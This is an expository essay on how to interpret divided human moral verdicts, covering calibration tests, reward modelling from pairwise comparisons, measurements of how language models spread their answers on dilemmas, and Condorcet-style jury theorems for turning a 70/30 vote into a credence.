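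A later paper, *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024), develops this idea into a guarantee that a model's estimate of how much labels vary matches the true average over the cases that receive the same prediction. Its methods need several independent labels for each case, and the data required grows quickly with the number of possible labels.

In Lourie and colleagues' tests, keeping all the votes helped a little. They had crowd workers compare pairs of actions and say which was less ethical, with at least five workers per pair. RoBERTa's loss on these comparisons was 0.578 after training on majority labels and 0.570 with either soft labels or the Dirichlet method. They estimated that a perfect forecaster of the votes would reach 0.495, so most of the gap remained. Unlike soft labels, the Dirichlet method could also represent uncertainty about the forecast.

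The narrowing from Beta(0.7, 0.3) to Beta(70, 30) represents greater certainty about t, a vote share, rather than greater moral confidence. If researchers polled the whole population and found that exactly 70 percent said "wrong", the distribution could shrink to a single point at 0.7, and someone who knew all this could still wonder whether the nurse did wrong. Lourie and colleagues present their work as descriptive ethics, the study of what people judge, and for that purpose they need a forecast of t.

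### Two tests for the same number

Researchers test a model's probabilities in two ways, which Baan and colleagues set side by side in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*. On the first reading, the probability is the model's confidence that its own prediction is correct. The test is whether, for every confidence level q,

Pr(the prediction is correct | the model's highest probability is q) = q

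On the second reading, the probability is the share of a population that would choose a label. The test is whether, for every case x and every label k,

Pr(a person chooses k | the case is x) = f(k; x)

where f(k; x) is the probability the model gives to label k in case x. A researcher can check the first equation only over many cases, by counting how often predictions made at the same confidence turn out to be correct. The second has to hold in each case separately.

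Common explanations of calibration do not distinguish the probability that an annotator chooses a label from the probability that the model gets the label right. Baan and colleagues cite the explanation that an event with a 70 percent probability should occur 70 percent of the time, where the "event" could be either an annotator's choice or a correct prediction.

The difference matters when people are divided. Suppose annotators split 70/30 in favour of "wrong" on each of 1,000 dilemmas, and one model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 every time. If the majority label counts as correct, the model is right in all 1,000 cases but its confidence is only 0.7, a calibration error of 0.30. If a randomly chosen annotator's label counts as correct, the model is right in about 700 cases and its error is about 0. A second model gives "wrong" a probability of 1.0 every time. Its error is 0 against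 the majority labels and about 0.30 against the random annotator's. Each model is therefore well calibrated on one test and badly calibrated on the other.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found the same effect in real data. They used pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hypothetical classifier that reproduced the vote shares exactly had a calibration error of 0.25 against majority labels. RoBERTa, which was much worse at matching the shares, had an error of 0.14. Temperature scaling, a standard adjustment that makes all of a model's probabilities less extreme, cut RoBERTa's error to 0.03. But the average distance between RoBERTa's probabilities and the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

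Both tests score the model against people's labels, so neither measures whether the model is appropriately confident about ethics. For 0.7 to be a calibrated credence in the 1,000 dilemmas, the act would have to be wrong in 700 of them. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) states this condition for multiple-choice questions with correct answers. Among questions where an option gets a given share of the vote, that option must be correct at the same rate. If the majority were right in 900 of the 1,000 dilemmas, the first model would be underconfident by 0.2 and the second overconfident by 0.1. Nobody can run this count for moral dilemmas without first assuming which answers are right.

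*Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity* (Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2024) describes calibration in factual settings as a comparison between a model's confidence and the ground truth. It then uses the same word for how closely a model's answer probabilities match annotators' judgments on the *SCRUPLES* data. That match is reasonable to measure, but calling a model "calibrated" on moral dilemmas could easily mislead readers into thinking its moral confidence is justified.

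Baan and colleagues recommend that the model's main probabilities represent variation among people, and that a separate component estimate when the model is likely to be mistaken. This would avoid using one number for both. It would not supply a moral credence, because someone would still have to decide what the second component should count as a mistake.

### From votes to rewards

Developers often train chat models on comparisons. An annotator reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which scores replies, and then train the chat model to produce replies that score highly.

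Suppose reply A says that the nurse was wrong to break her promise, reply B says that she was right, and 70 of 100 annotators pick A. In the standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is A's reward minus B's. The loss is the same as for soft labels, with this probability in place of q, so it is smallest when the probability equals 0.7. At that point d is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

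This gap of 0.85 can come from a population in which everyone wavers or from one split into two firm camps. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) also considers people who have no preference but must choose anyway. If 40 people prefer A and the other 60 choose at random, A gets about 70 votes and B gets about 30, although nobody prefers B.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that researchers cannot tell from anonymous forced choices which of these populations they are studying. Asking the same people again identifies lasting disagreement, as it did for the verdicts on the nurse. Letting people abstain identifies those without a preference. Researchers need both methods to tell all these populations apart. The distinction matters for training because a developer might average out random wavering, tailor replies to people who firmly disagree, and ask for more information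 when many have no preference.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that comparison data basically encode how often people prefer one item to another, whatever causes those preferences. Preferring A to B doesn't imply that B is unacceptable. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even training methods designed for diverse preferences can lose the information that several answers are acceptable if they reduce those answers to a single target.

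### Hidden context

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) introduced the term "hidden context" for anything that affects annotators' choices but is not part of the reward model's input. It includes who the annotator is, what mood they are in and which instructions they received.

Their main example is a college admissions chatbot that learns from mostly high-income users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the reward model gives that information a low score. The users who need it lose far more without it than the others gain. The nurse's case could work the same way. Suppose each of the 70 people who prefer A would lose 1 unit of satisfaction from getting B, while each of the 30 others would lose 10 units from getting A. B is then better by 2.3 units on average, but the reward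 model still scores A higher by 0.85.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average benefit. They also prove that standard reward training ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the alternatives. A reward that looks like an estimate of quality therefore partly reflects a voting rule that the developers may not have chosen deliberately.

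Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a range of scores for each reply, described in one version by a mean and a standard deviation. They tested it on data in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which criterion each had used. The replies explained 0.89 of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the mixture, so the model had detected the conflict.

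Using the spread also made the model less likely to prefer harmful replies. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one 25 percent of the time. A version that used the low end of each reply's score range did so 13 percent of the time, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

The spread in a distributional reward model represents conflict in the feedback, which would remain even with unlimited data. The width of Beta(0.7, 0.3) instead measures doubt about the vote share, which enough votes on the case would remove. Both describe annotators, so a wide spread for reply A does not measure doubt about whether the nurse acted wrongly.

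*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) later tested whether reward models reflect splits among annotators in ordinary chat data. It studied two datasets with several annotators per comparison, and found diverging preferences in 39 percent of one and 24 percent of the other. It then tested whether a small reward gap identified the comparisons on which annotators sharply diverged, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bradley-Terry models scored 0.44 and 0.49, even though they had trained on every annotator's vote. A model with a mean and a variance for each reply scored 0.62 and 0.58, which is better but far from reliable.

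The derivation of 0.85 describes the best fit to a comparison whose votes are known, so the poor result does not contradict it. Zhang and colleagues tested the models on new comparisons, where a model has to predict the votes from the text. When each reply gets a single score, a small gap between two scores can also mean either that people are indifferent or that they are sharply divided. Many of the splits had little to do with ethics. The length of the reply played a part in 38 percent of the disagreements in one dataset and 44 percent in the other.

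Researchers are still developing this approach. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains models to predict a mean and a standard deviation from soft labels, and adds two reference points, or anchors. But according to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many prominent developers reduce the votes to a majority label before fitting the reward model. In the nurse's case, this changes the target from 0.7 to 1, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between A and B grows.

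A chat model can lose the 70/30 split even if the reward model preserves it. The usual training objective rewards high-scoring replies and penalises the chat model for moving too far from its starting point. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal solution, in which the chat model's probability for each reply is proportional to its starting probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Suppose A and B are the only possible replies and the chat model starts out equally likely to give either. With β = 1, it ends up giving A 70 percent of the time. With the same annotator votes but β = 5, the odds become (7/3)^5, or about 69 to 1, and it gives A almost 99 percent of the time.

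## How language models answer when people disagree

Researchers usually test a trained model on a case like the nurse's by running it many times and counting the verdicts. They can also read the probability that the model gives to each possible next word, or prompt it for a number. A model might output "wrong" in 98 of 100 runs, give its confidence as 80 percent, and predict that 70 percent of people would agree. These figures would not contradict one another, because they measure different things.

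Much of this work follows the pattern of *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023), which gave 28 models 687 scenarios with an obvious answer and 680 without one. The study measured consistency under repeated sampling by varying the wording of the questions and the order of the options and recording how often each model chose each action. In the ambiguous scenarios, most models divided their choices, though some had clear preferences.

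### Matching the votes on everyday dilemmas

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo and colleagues compared such frequencies with human votes. They collected posts from the second half of 2024 on the Reddit forum that Lourie and colleagues had used. GPT-4o mini rewrote the posts, and the researchers kept only the roughly 7 percent that it never recognised as coming from the forum, to reduce the risk that models would recall the original thread. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 judgments, an average of 32 per dilemma.

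Each model then gave as many judgments as people had. The gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts averaged about 0.25 for GPT models and 0.28 for Claude models, although the paper's appendix lists slightly larger gaps for individual Claude models, from 0.29 to 0.33. A panel of different models had the smallest gap, at 0.22. Telling a model to answer as a Reddit user of a particular age and gender did not make the gap smaller than that of the best single models.

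The gap was small where nearly everyone agreed and grew as opinion divided. In the most evenly split dilemmas, it reached about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a model that always sides with the majority has a gap of 0.05 when people split 95/5, 0.30 when they split 70/30 and 0.50 when they split evenly. One thoughtful person with steady views would show the same rise. The GPT models evidently varied their answers somewhat, because a model that always gave the same answer to a dilemma would have had a gap of about 0.5 in the evenly split ones.

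The gap measures how closely a model's vote shares match people's, but it depends partly on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words. At temperature 1 the model samples words in proportion to their probabilities, and at 0 it almost always picks the most likely one. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 widened the gap from 0.25 to 0.34 for GPT-4o mini and from 0.29 to 0.41 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new training. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026), which also relies on repeated sampling, warns that randomness from sampling is conceptually distinct from human disagreement. People may read a text differently because of their culture or background, whereas temperature only changes how evenly a model spreads its choices.

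### Producing a spread with value profiles

Russo and colleagues also tried to narrow the gap with a method called Dynamic Moral Profiling. They extracted the values that people and models had mentioned in their reasons and grouped them into 60 types. For each topic, they built a distribution over these values that starts from how often people mention each value overall and can depart moderately from it. To answer a dilemma with 32 human votes, the method draws 32 value profiles from the topic's distribution. Each profile is a short list of weighted values, and the model judges the case once under each. For the nurse, the model might weigh honesty and respect in one run, and compassion and well-being in another.

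The average gap fell from the panel's 22 points to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3 percent improvement. In the dilemmas with the least consensus, the gap fell from 31 points to 5. Profiles built from the six broad categories of Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what moral judgments are based on, brought no improvement, so the finer list of values seems to matter.

The 5-point figure is surprisingly low, because two separate samples of 32 answers from an evenly split population would differ by about 10 points on average through chance alone. Perhaps the evenly split dilemmas had far more votes than average, or some feature of the procedure made the two sets of answers more alike than independent samples would be.

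The method brings the model's vote shares closer to people's by varying the instructions. A model could give the same verdict every time under a given profile and still produce a 70/30 split if 70 percent of the profiles favour keeping the promise. Its answers would resemble those of a population of people who are sure of their answers but have different values. The result shows that a model can imitate a divided public, but not whether the model is unsure of anything.

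### Steady advice on questions that divide people

Models can also be very consistent when they give everyday advice. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used 2,262 situations in which a user asks which of two things to do. In one, a manager frightened of layoffs asks whether to admit this fear to an equally frightened team. Ten annotators chose between the two actions in each situation, and the researchers sampled 20 replies from each of 25 models.

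Where the annotators were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 91 percent of its replies on average. When the researchers took one reply from each of ten models from different families, agreement never dropped below 83 percent. A user who disliked one assistant's advice would probably get the same advice from another.

These percentages measure consistency, both within a model and between models. The situations test traits such as empathy and assertiveness, so most are not questions of right and wrong. The prompt's instruction to commit to one action also discouraged replies that set out both sides. A model with only a slight preference for one action could still recommend it 20 times out of 20. Taubenfeld and colleagues call their comparison a diagnostic and do not argue that an assistant should sample its advice from the population.

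Models may still disagree more where people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) had 13 models label texts and found that they disagreed much more on the texts that divided human coders. The task was general text labelling, but the result suggests that disagreement among models can help identify divisive cases even if models agree with each other more than people do.

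### What "overconfident" means in a comparison with votes

Sauter and Schirmer gave 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' ambiguous scenarios to 22 models. The newest, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from autumn 2025. Each model answered each scenario 60 times, with three wordings, two orders of the options and ten repeats of each combination. Most models were now decisive, usually in favour of keeping the moral rule at stake, and most developers' newer models were more decisive than their older ones. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two of the models made little difference.

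They then compared the models with their human survey on 20 scenarios and described recent Claude and GPT models as overconfident. One of their measures is the share of scenarios in which the rule-breaking action gets between 30 and 70 percent of the choices. That share was 60 percent for people and at most 20 percent for those models.

Their other measure is cross-entropy, the loss also used to train models on soft labels, with the human share as the target. It is high when a model almost always picks an action that many people reject. GPT-5.1 scored 3.44, while Claude 3 Haiku, an older and smaller model, scored 0.76. GPT-4o mini agreed with the survey most often on whether people favoured an action or were split, matching it in 65 percent of scenarios. It still scored 2.80 because its choices were so one-sided.

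If a model picks the same action 60 times out of 60 and even one person picks the other, its cross-entropy is infinite unless researchers cap the penalty, so scores for consistent models depend partly on the cap. Erratic models can score well. Llama-2-7B-Chat had the best (lowest) cross-entropy, 0.74, but agreed with the survey in only 30 percent of scenarios. If the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual, a coin flip would have scored 0.69, which is better than any of the models.

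Both measures assess how closely the models' answers match vote shares, and a mismatch does not by itself show overconfidence about what is right. The researchers asked the models to choose an action and did not ask how sure they were. Someone only 60% confident that breaking the rule is right could still choose to break it 60 times out of 60, and by these measures she would look certain.

Even if a model's choice frequencies expressed its credence, whether it was overconfident would depend on how often its answers were right, as with the 1,000 dilemmas that split 70/30. A critic who relies on the votes would first have to show that they are good evidence about which answer is right.

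The survey was not designed to provide that evidence. It told participants that there were no right or wrong answers and asked them to go with their gut feeling. The sample was also small, because each participant saw only one of four versions of each scenario, and about 33 people judged the basic version that the researchers used for this comparison. Chance could move the share giving an answer by 17 points either way, so an evenly divided public could easily appear to split 65/35.

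### Making a model less certain

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, measured a model's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigns to the next token, a word or piece of a word. They used scenarios in the style of the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. They started each reply with "Case" and compared the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. They treated a probability near 0.5 as uncertainty and one near 0 or 1 as confidence.

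In one study of 32 open models, confidence varied more from model to model than from one moral question to another. Most Gemma models were confident and Llama models tended to be less so, whatever the question. People in the original experiment strongly preferred to save more lives but had no such clear preference between swerving and staying on course. A token probability of 0.6 from one model and 0.95 from another may therefore reflect how developers built and trained the models more than how hard the dilemma is.

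Kwon and colleagues then made the models noisier with dropout, which randomly switches off some of the attention weights a model uses to draw on the rest of the text. They used rates of 5 and 10 percent. To measure alignment with people, they estimated how much each of nine features affects the choices of people and of each model, such as how much being young raises a character's chance of being spared. They then calculated the distance between the two sets of nine numbers.

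With 10 percent dropout, the distance fell for 24 of the 32 models, rose for seven and stayed the same for one. For Llama-3.1-70B it fell from 0.703 to 0.550. The distance measures alignment with people's average preferences, a looser test than matching the vote share in each dilemma.

Noise alone could produce some of this improvement. Random choices favour neither side, so adding randomness tends to shrink a model's preferences towards zero. If a model spares the young far more consistently than people do, this brings its choices closer to theirs. Where people's own preferences are strong, shrinkage can move the model further from them, and Kwon and colleagues report that dropout can worsen alignment on age and on humans versus pets.

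It is also doubtful that the models became less sure about individual dilemmas. The researchers divided total uncertainty into the average uncertainty within each scenario and a remainder, called mutual information, which reflects how much the model's probabilities differ between scenarios. Suppose one model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in every scenario. Its total uncertainty is 0.47 bits, all of it within scenarios. Another model gives "Case 1" a probability of 0.9 in half the scenarios and 0.1 in the rest. Its total uncertainty is 1 bit, but it is just as confident about each scenario as the first model, and the extra 0.53 bits is mutual information.

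Dropout raised mutual information, meaning that the models' probabilities varied more from one scenario to the next, possibly just because dropout is random. But the models' average confidence within scenarios barely changed, which fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that reducing overconfidence brought the models closer to people.

### Detecting moral content in a text

In Skorski and Landowska's *Beyond Human Judgment*, models label the moral content of texts, as the annotators in Ren and colleagues' study do, rather than judging acts. The models are prompted to identify whether a text expresses concerns such as care, fairness or loyalty.

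The study compared Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick with nearly 700 annotators, using more than 100,000 texts. It assumed that each text has a true label and estimated it from the annotators' votes, giving more weight to annotators who seemed more reliable. If five annotators were each right 80 percent of the time and both labels were equally likely beforehand, a 3-to-2 vote would give the majority's label a probability of 0.8 rather than 0.6, its share of the vote.

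The models typically ranked among the top quarter of annotators when judged against these estimated labels. They missed 19.4 percent of the moral content on average, compared with 52.7 percent for people, but wrongly reported moral content more often, at 16.1 percent against 10.1. The study measured classification accuracy, so its results are little evidence of how closely a model matches the split in people's votes or how confident it is that an act is wrong.

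### Asking about people and about what is right

A model that always gives the same verdict may still be able to predict that people will disagree. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) compared two ways of forecasting annotators' labels in 120 paired tests. Asking the model to state the distribution of labels predicted their spread better than sampling its answers repeatedly, but repeated sampling predicted the majority label better. The models in Russo and colleagues' study might therefore have come closer to the votes if asked directly to forecast them.

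*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) gave six models scenarios in which someone witnesses a crime committed by anyone from a stranger to a family member. The models answered yes or no to three questions: whether it is right to report the crime, whether people would report it and whether the model itself would report it. On average, the models called reporting right in more than 90 percent of cases but predicted that people would report in only about half. Their own decisions followed their judgments of what is right.

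The models evidently do not treat "right" and "what people do" as the same question. But the study's percentages count yes-or-no answers across many versions of the story. The models were not asked for a credence or a vote share, and their predictions were about behaviour. People often fail to do what they think is right, so a model could expect few people to report a brother and still expect most to say that one should. The predictions agreed closely with four annotators' answers on 80 cases, but the annotators had judged whether the crime should be reported, so this agreement does not test predictions about what people do.

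A direct test on the nurse's case would ask a model how probable it is that she acted wrongly, and separately how many of 100 people would say she did. The wording matters because a rating of how wrong an act is describes its seriousness, not the probability that it is wrong. *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026) asked two models for such ratings of various acts, from 0 to 100. Someone could be certain that breaking the promise was wrong and still rate it only 20 on that scale.

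A model's stated confidence can also be nearly meaningless. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) examined 31 replies to trolley problems. Every reply included a numerical confidence rating, even though seven of the 16 replies in one set never chose an action. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked for their confidence as a percentage give a near-maximum figure more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are correct. Larger models may do better, but their self-descriptions can be unreliable too. All 25 models that Taubenfeld and colleagues tested rated themselves as low in impulsiveness, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time in situations where people disagreed.

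Researchers could partly check whether a model separates its estimate of the vote share from its credence that an act is wrong by telling it that 90 of 100 people had said "wrong". Its estimate of the vote share should move close to 0.9. If its credence always moved to 0.9 as well, regardless of the case or the voters, the model would probably just be copying the poll result.

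## What a 70/30 vote says about which answer is right

Suppose that the nurse either acted wrongly or did not, and that each annotator's verdict is a fallible signal of which is true. The 70 votes for "wrong" are then evidence about the nurse's action as well as about the annotators. Robinson (2023), in *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, calls this an epistemic approach to disagreement and distinguishes it from using people's views as input to a fair compromise. The epistemic approach requires a rule for converting votes into a credence, and the best-known rule almost never converts a 70/30 vote into a credence of 0.7.

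### Condorcet's theorem and the margin of votes

The rule goes back to a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem assumes that one of two possible answers is right, that each voter picks it with the same probability p, called the voter's competence, and that the voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, the majority's chance of being right rises as the group grows and approaches 1. The majority of 101 voters is right about 98 percent of the time if their competence is 0.6, but about 2 percent of the time if it is 0.4.

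These percentages apply before anyone has voted. Once the votes are in, we want the probability that the nurse acted wrongly given a particular count, say h votes for "wrong" and k for "not wrong". If she did act wrongly, the probability of those votes is p^h (1 − p)^k. If she did not, it is (1 − p)^h p^k. The ratio of the two is the factor by which the votes should change our odds. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, derives the result from Bayes's theorem:

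posterior odds = prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^(h − k)

Each vote for "not wrong" cancels one for "wrong", so only the margin h − k matters. List compares a 12–0 vote with a 507–493 vote. The second is nearly tied, but it is stronger evidence because its margin is larger, 14 against 12. With even prior odds and a competence of 0.6, the credence is 0.992 after the unanimous vote and 0.997 after the close one.

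Under the same assumptions, a 7–3 vote in the nurse's case multiplies the odds that she acted wrongly by 1.5^4, or about 5, which gives a credence of about 0.84. A 70–30 vote has the same proportion but a margin of 40 rather than 4, so the odds rise to about 11 million to one. If competence is 0.45, the same 70–30 vote gives odds of about 3,000 to one that she did not act wrongly.

A person's prior credence also matters, at least in small votes. Condorcet's formula implicitly used even prior odds, while List's version lets them vary. Someone who starts with a credence of 0.1 that the nurse acted wrongly should end at 0.36 after the 7–3 vote.

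The formula gives 0.7 for a 70–30 vote if competence is about 0.505. But 100 voters who are that close to guessing should split almost evenly. A count of 70 would be nearly four standard deviations above the expected 50.5 and would occur less than once in 10,000 tries, so it would be strong evidence that competence is not 0.505.

The formula also assumes that all voters are equally likely to be right. Suppose the 70 people who say "wrong" each have a 0.55 chance of being right, and the 30 who disagree each have a 0.7 chance. The combined evidence from the votes then favours the minority's answer by more than 80,000 to one.

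List shows that the margin loses its special role if voters are better at recognising one answer than the other. Suppose the annotators say "wrong" about 80 percent of the time when an act is wrong, and about 60 percent of the time when it is not. A count of 70 is midway between the 80 we would expect if the nurse acted wrongly and the 60 we would expect if she did not. Counts vary less around 80 than around 60, so a count of 70 is more surprising if she acted wrongly than if she did not. The credence that she acted wrongly is therefore about 0.34, even though 70 percent of the annotators say she did.

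### When nobody knows how competent the voters are

So far we have treated competence as a known number, but nobody has measured it for moral questions, because that would require a list of right answers. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, propose inferring it from the vote. If many people vote independently, the share who choose the right answer will be close to their average competence, p. If the vote is 70 to 30, p must therefore be about 0.70 if the majority is right, or about 0.30 if it is wrong.

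On this reading, 0.7 is the probability that a randomly chosen voter is right, provided the majority is right. It is not the probability that the majority is right, which is close to 1 if each voter has a 0.70 chance of being right and close to 0 if that chance is 0.30.

Goodin and Estlund suggest that charitable people, who presume that others are more often right than wrong, will find it hard to believe that the voters' competence is 0.30 rather than 0.70, and so will side with the majority. Charity helps less after a vote of 50.1 to 49.9, since a competence of 0.499 is about as believable as one of 0.501.

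Goodin and Estlund also describe votes that should arouse suspicion. If an electorate is 90 percent white and divides 90 to 10 on a racially charged issue, the voters may have been tracking race rather than truth. A 70/30 vote among the annotators would deserve similar suspicion if the 70 were patients and the 30 were patients' relatives. Another example is the US Senate's vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution, which authorised force in Vietnam with only two senators opposed. It is hard to believe that the senators were either 98 percent or 2 percent reliable. Goodin and Estlund think it more plausible that the senators all relied on President Johnson's false account.

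Some moral datasets offer more than two verdicts, which makes the inference looser. Goodin and Estlund consider four options that receive 40, 30, 15 and 15 percent of the vote. Average competence is 0.40 if the leading option is right and at most 0.30 if another option is right. The leading option can still be almost certainly right in a large electorate, as long as each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any one of the others.

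In *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified*, Dietrich (2008) explains why an observer cannot easily tell whether voters' competence is high or low. Evidence can mislead everyone, as when an innocent defendant confesses. An observer who sees that the circumstances of a case push people strongly towards one answer can conclude only that competence is close to 1 or close to 0, and would have to know the right answer already to tell which.

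In the extreme case, someone's beliefs about the annotators' competence are symmetric about one half, so she finds 0.7 as plausible as 0.3, 0.9 as plausible as 0.1, and so on. For her, a count of 70 is just as probable if the nurse acted wrongly and the annotators are good judges as if the nurse did not and the annotators are bad ones. The vote should therefore not change her credence, however many people take part.

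In *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*, Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) take a more favourable view of voters, treating every competence from 0.5 to 1 as equally likely before the vote. They then use the vote to update these probabilities. The more lopsided the vote, the easier the question probably was for the voters. The majority is right with probability 0.9995 after a 10–0 vote, but only 0.8839 after a 56–44 vote, even though the margin is 12 votes instead of 10.

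They prove that as the group grows, the probability that the majority is right falls towards one half if the margin in votes stays fixed, but rises towards 1 if the majority's share stays fixed. This fits common sense better than the claim that 507–493 is stronger evidence than 12–0. But they assume that each voter is at least as likely to be right as wrong, and on a moral question that assumption may itself be in dispute.

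On one view of competence, the vote share is almost exactly the right credence. Suppose someone thinks a competence of 0.7 is 7/3 times as plausible as 0.3, a competence of 0.9 is nine times as plausible as 0.1, and so on. One prior of this kind has the density 2p, which gives a one-in-four chance that the voters are worse than guessing. With this prior and even prior odds about the nurse, h votes for "wrong" out of n give that answer a credence of exactly (h + 1)/(n + 2). For 70 votes out of 100, that is 71/102, or about 0.696, the same as the statistician's forecast for the next annotator.

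The table shows the credence that the nurse acted wrongly under each assumption, always starting from even odds.

| Assumption about competence | 7–3 | 70–30 | 700–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.0003 | under 0.0001 |
| Known to be 0.505 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.9997 |
| Known to be 0.6 | 0.84 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| Unknown, all values from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
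| Unknown, all values from 0.5 to 1 equally likely | 0.89 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| Unknown, density 2p | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When competence is unknown and the vote is large, the credence in the majority's answer depends almost entirely on how plausible a competence of 0.7 was before the vote, compared with one of 0.3. Asking more people does not help with that comparison.

So a person can use a vote share as a credence without contradicting herself, but she is then relying on a specific opinion about how well the public judges the question, and that opinion won't suit every question. In the slaveholding society, none of the 100 free citizens say that owning slaves is wrong. The density 2p and even prior odds then give a credence of 1/102, or about 0.01, that it is wrong. A reader who is nearly certain that it is wrong must have started with far better odds than even, or think that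 those citizens were probably bad judges of slavery.

### When votes are not independent

In *What is special about the proportion?* (2003), List examined when the proportion of votes alone would determine the credence that the majority is right. If voters are independent and equally competent, each voter's probability of being right must fall as the group size n grows, according to the formula p(n) = 1/(1 + e^(−c/n)) for some constant c. For every 70/30 split to give a credence of 0.7, c has to be about 2.12. A person judging alone would then be right 89 percent of the time, each member of a group of ten 55 percent, and each member of a group of 100 only 50.5 percent. Other splits would also give credences fairly close to their vote shares, such as 0.60 for 60/40 and 0.78 for 80/20, but a unanimous vote would give only 0.89.

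List shows that Condorcet's theorem fails in a group that fits the formula, but leaves open whether any real group does. He suggests that competence might decline because people on large juries each have less influence and so may make less effort. This explanation seems weak for annotators, who often won't know how many other people are labelling the same case.

If the proportion matters, it is more likely because votes are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that voters who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, language, concepts and even a hot or noisy room. People who grew up in one culture may all have learned to give promises too much or too little weight, and would then tend to misjudge the nurse in the same way.

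Voters can also influence one another. On the Reddit forum that Lourie and colleagues studied, commenters tag their verdicts and other users vote those comments up or down, according to the Australian National University (ANU). Late commenters can therefore see which verdict is winning. *Studying the "Wisdom of Crowds" at Scale* reports that researchers disagree about whether such influence makes crowds more or less accurate, since other people's answers can also be informative. Either way, a verdict that partly copies earlier ones adds less evidence than an independent one.

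A rough correction from survey statistics treats n votes as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, where r is the correlation between each pair of votes. Statisticians use it to work out how precise an average is, and it assumes that every pair of voters is equally correlated.

With r = 0.1, 100 votes count as about nine, and 10,000 count as about ten. If competence is 0.6, a 70/30 split gives a credence in the majority's answer of 0.82 with 100 voters and 0.84 with 10,000. The proportion matters much more than the number of voters, as in List's special case, but here individual competence doesn't have to fall as the group grows.

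If each voter has a competence of 0.7, the credence in the majority answer equals its vote share only if the 100 votes carry as much information as 2.5 independent ones. Split 70/30, 2.5 votes give a margin of one vote, and one vote from a person with a competence of 0.7 gives a credence of 0.7. For the 100 votes to carry so little information, the correlation between them, r, would have to be about 0.39. It is hard to find out whether moral verdicts are that strongly correlated, because r measures only the agreement that remains once the right answer is fixed. People also agree when they are all good judges, and we would need to know the right answers to separate the two kinds of agreement.

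Repeated answers from one source are strongly correlated. In the kidney study by Boerstler and colleagues, 52 people judged the same pair of patients up to 20 times each, but those answers amounted to far fewer than a thousand independent judgments. Likewise, sixty replies from a single language model give little more evidence about a dilemma than one reply.

Shared knowledge can even make a majority vote less accurate than the average voter. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, had art professionals estimate the prices of 90 artworks. The professionals presumably knew that expensive works are rare and could rely on this when a piece was unfamiliar. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 percent chance of correctly placing it above $30,000, but the majority did so only 10 percent of the time. Adding up the votes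 counted this shared knowledge once for each professional.

Dietrich argues that it is hard to justify assuming both independence and competence. If we consider only the nurse's case, with its exact wording and everything else the annotators have in common, their remaining errors may well be independent, but we don't know whether that wording misleads most of them. If we consider moral cases in general, it is more plausible that people are usually right, but their errors are not independent, because a misleading case will lead many of them to the same wrong answer.

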